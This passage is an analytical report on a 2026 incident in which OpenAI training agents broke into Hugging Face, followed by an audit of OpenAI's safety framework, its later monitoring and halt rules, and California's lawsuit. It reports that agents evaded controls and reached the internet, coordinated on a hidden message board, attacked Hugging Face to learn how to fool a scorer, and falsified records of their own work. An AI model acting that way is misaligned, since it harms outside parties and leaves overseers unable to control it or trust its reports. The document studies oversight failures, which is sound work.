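OpenAI's account of the break-in and the independent one, by METR and the research group Redwood Research, both came out on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's covers the whole episode, while the independent one concentrates on the week of the attack.

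According to OpenAI, agents in training were leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service by mid-May, two months earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this and saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

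A week later, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI shut the service down after finding that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board and again reached the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

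Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Because they had no honest way to solve these tasks, agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

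The agents also organized themselves. METR estimates that one agent gave out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

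Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained extensive access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI still didn't know its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' involvement on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

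Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and its own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was left out except where the report notes it.

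METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It acknowledges that some of its judgment calls in drafting were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A LessWrong reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The reader has a point, because the warnings in May and June matter most for judging compliance, and nearly everything the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

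### How the eight statements held up

OpenAI seems to have kept most of the eight statements, and the break-in happened anyway.

| Statement | In July 2026 | Verdict | Had critics named the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards | OpenAI tested agents without the safeguards it uses in its products | Silent, if a test is not a deployment | Partly: AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project had questioned this entry |
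| Security controls | On-call staff answered alerts, but many research workloads shared one credential | Probably not followed in part | No |
| Halt at Critical | OpenAI had not designated any model Critical | Followed but insufficient | Yes: AI Lab Watch |
| Safeguards during development | OpenAI had underestimated the model | Followed but insufficient | Yes: AI Lab Watch |
| Development checkpoint | OpenAI had underestimated the model | Followed but insufficient | Partly: Collman and colleagues, about an older version |
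| Undermining safeguards | A team saw agents getting around controls in May, but the rule concerns the safety argument for a deployment | Silent | Yes: Coggins and colleagues |
| Review of failing safeguards | OpenAI made repairs in early July; there is no public sign of a wider review in May or June | Followed in July but insufficient; probably not followed earlier | No |
| Final decisions | On-call staff let a test continue on 27 June | Silent | Partly: Coggins and colleagues examined who can overrule whom |

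The first verdict depends on what "deployment" means. If running tens of thousands of agents in a test counts as a large-scale internal deployment, OpenAI broke its rule. But the framework describes tests as something OpenAI does before deploying a model, so "silent" is the better verdict. It means that OpenAI did not break the rule, but also that the rule did not apply to some of the company's riskiest work.

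The verdict on security controls is the most serious for compliance. In the framework, OpenAI promises to limit access to what each job needs, but it says many research workloads used the same credential, which it removed from new workloads only in early July. The framework mentions "external and internal adversaries", which seems to include an agent that takes over an internal service, though OpenAI could answer that it wrote these controls to stop thieves and disloyal staff. The verdict assumes that at least one of the two models involved counted as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol very likely did, because OpenAI had treated the older GPT-5.3-Codex as High since February.

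Whether the halt rule applied is harder to judge, because the attack resembles OpenAI's definition of Critical. A model is Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI concluded in its report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". But OpenAI first designated a model Critical in September, and that was Astra, a different model.

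OpenAI could reasonably reply that the threshold describes what one model can do, whereas this attack took hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and using passwords that people had already exposed online. But then the policy has another gap, because OpenAI has no threshold for what many copies can do together.

Two other statements depended on a forecast. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the escaped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that takes effect only when the company predicts danger gives no protection when the company fails to predict it. A better default would apply the safeguards until someone shows that the model doesn't need them.

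The decision on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The alert was real, and people investigated it and correctly identified its source. But the framework didn't require anyone to stop a test in which agents were getting around their controls. It reserved final decisions about deployment for leadership but didn't name anyone to make this one. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication even after the outage in July. It also acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

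In OpenAI's favor, the break-in also did far less harm than the framework is meant to prevent, and OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards on purpose, to measure the models' full ability. In its later experiments, the setup it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but the same failure of containment could have done far more damage if the agents had needed something from a hospital or a power company.

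Critics had identified three of the eight gaps before July and parts of three more. AI Lab Watch had pointed out that only cyber capability triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical models. Coggins and colleagues had found that the framework asked for little more than research on AI that pursues its own goals. None of these critics seems to have identified the missing rule about containing tests, so blaming OpenAI for that gap relies more on hindsight.

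Critics also raised concerns unrelated to the July incident. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an earlier critique, objected strongly to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion as a risk category. That objection may still be right. An auditor who leaves out such concerns and counts only the warnings that came true would overrate how well the critics predicted the incident.

### What OpenAI changed in August and November

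Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. On 18 August, it announced new rules for monitoring and security, and on 18 November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The table below audits both announcements under the same headings as the original eight statements.

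| Statement | Who acts | Trigger | How firmly it binds | Hazard | Evidence to look for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** (August) | Automated detectors and investigators | Reinforcement learning or testing with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Firm, but outside the framework | Evading oversight, exceeding permissions | Share of runs monitored | Much stronger: covers tests |
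| **Alerts and pauses** (August) | Safety, security and research teams | Concerning activity for an alert; a likely breach of a critical security boundary for a pause | A target for alerts; an expectation that staff will pause | Evading oversight, exceeding permissions | Times of alerts and pauses | Stronger: has numbers, owners and a default |
| **Isolation** (August) | OpenAI | Work involving Astra or cyber models | Firm, but outside the framework | Exceeding permissions | Results of simulated attacks | Stronger, but no measurable standard |
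| **Evidence of alignment** (August) | OpenAI | All of training | Firm wording, but no required level | Evading oversight | Not stated | Weak: any improvement could count |
| **New framework** (August) | OpenAI | None | A promise without a date | All | Publication | Apparently not fulfilled yet |
| **Offline training** (November) | Monitoring software | A model in training reaches the internet | Description | Exceeding permissions | Records of automatic stops | Good design: does not wait for staff |
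| **Fast halt** (November) | Whoever gives the order | An order to stop | Description | Resisting shutdown | Timed drills | Has a number, but the clock starts only with the order |
| **Internal use and release** (November) | OpenAI | A model enters either stage | Description | Misuse, evading oversight | Test results and monitoring records | Evidence of practice, not a commitment |

The August rules are an improvement. In June, the people who investigated the alert could let the test continue. Now, for the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alert was not a false alarm, so under this rule the test should have stopped if the system had rated the alert as serious enough. OpenAI has not published a precise definition of a "critical security boundary", so outsiders can't tell whether the system would have given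 the alert that rating.

One weakness of the trigger for monitoring is that someone has to judge whether a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and underestimating a model was part of what went wrong in July. For Astra, OpenAI avoids this problem by monitoring all use with tools. OpenAI's technical report sets a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has tools, which would remove the need to judge capability, but the firm rule covers less than that.

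OpenAI also says that its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, pausing the agents within an hour of the alert would have prevented the breach. The claim is plausible but weak as evidence, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying this attack. A fairer test would use attacks that the monitor's developers had never seen. METR did not assess the new system.

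Monitors can also become targets, as OpenAI's October disclosure about its own agents showed. The automatic stop described in November is valuable partly because no one has to answer an alert, but it still depends on a monitor detecting that the model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also runs training in environments without an internet connection, which provides a second barrier if the monitor fails.

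In August, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, and there is some evidence that it followed through. By 9 November, it had announced Control Room, which its news page, *Safety*, describes as a way "to track and stop AI workloads". An auditor would still want to see a timed drill.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the break-in, describes a separate case of internal use. OpenAI gave a small number of staff a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This shows that OpenAI can stop using a model when something goes wrong. But staff were already using the model when the problems appeared, which is a reason not to rely on a single round of tests before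 internal use.

### The framework OpenAI has yet to publish

OpenAI does not appear to have put any of these changes into a new Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, it promised to "evolve" the document to bring the new safeguards together, but gave no date. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version. In late September, it was still working on a framework for its training practices. The latest items on its safety page on 10 November did not include a new version, and there has been no sign of one since.

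OpenAI therefore has a Critical model, but its framework never specified what safeguards such a model needs. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI can argue that it did so in its statements about Astra, which describe stronger security and monitoring, since the framework doesn't require the safeguards to be specified in the framework itself. That is probably enough to comply. But an outsider can't tell when OpenAI had finished specifying the safeguards and could continue development, so the firmest rule in the policy is hard to check.

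OpenAI could have published a short interim amendment containing the rules it already followed, such as the 30-minute limit before a pause. The delay in the framework itself has a reasonable explanation. OpenAI changed its research systems first, and a framework written in August might have needed rewriting by November. A hurried document could also have locked in poor rules.

Putting the rules in the framework would also bring them under SB 53. The law's penalties and its duty to explain changes may not apply to a post on a company's website, so OpenAI might now be able to double its alert target to an hour, or stop monitoring some tests, without giving the state a reason.

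An auditor should also ask for the record of OpenAI's last annual review. OpenAI promises in its framework to review it at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. If OpenAI carried it out and decided to change nothing, the auditor could learn from the record whether anyone considered the risk from agents under test, a few weeks before those agents began passing notes.

### California's lawsuit

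SB 53 played a small part in the immediate response. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are much older than SB 53. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them.

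Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. As *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) describes the state's case, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

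OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports and the stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has also called for industry-wide standards. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cites the break-in as a reason for governments to require developers to secure their systems.

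OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing so much, and punishing only the company that published its failures could encourage others to keep quiet. But the fact that other labs had the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, because a court or an auditor can find that a whole industry fell short.

The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 53 incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept from the public, the total for both defendants would be about $265,000 (53 × $2,500 × 2), a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

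The claim about deception could settle whether a company is liable when its safety statements are more reassuring than its practice. The distinction between descriptions and commitments would matter less here, because a false description can mislead people as easily as a broken promise. The claim could also cover OpenAI's August and November statements, which are not in the framework, if OpenAI fails to do what they describe. But companies might respond by publishing less or writing more vaguely.

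The nuisance claim comes closer to testing whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. If the state wins, a court would have decided that those safeguards endangered the public, regardless of what was in OpenAI's framework. The court would probably have to examine the warnings of May and June, and what OpenAI's staff knew at the time, to decide whether the danger was foreseeable. It would face the same problem of hindsight as an auditor, but it could demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath.

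Even if the state clearly won, a trial court's ruling would not bind other courts, and a finding about tests in July 2026 would not establish whether OpenAI's present safeguards are adequate. The parties could also settle without any finding about the safeguards. A settlement might still improve on the current policy if it made the 30-minute pause binding, gave a named person the duty to stop a test, and let someone outside OpenAI check the records.
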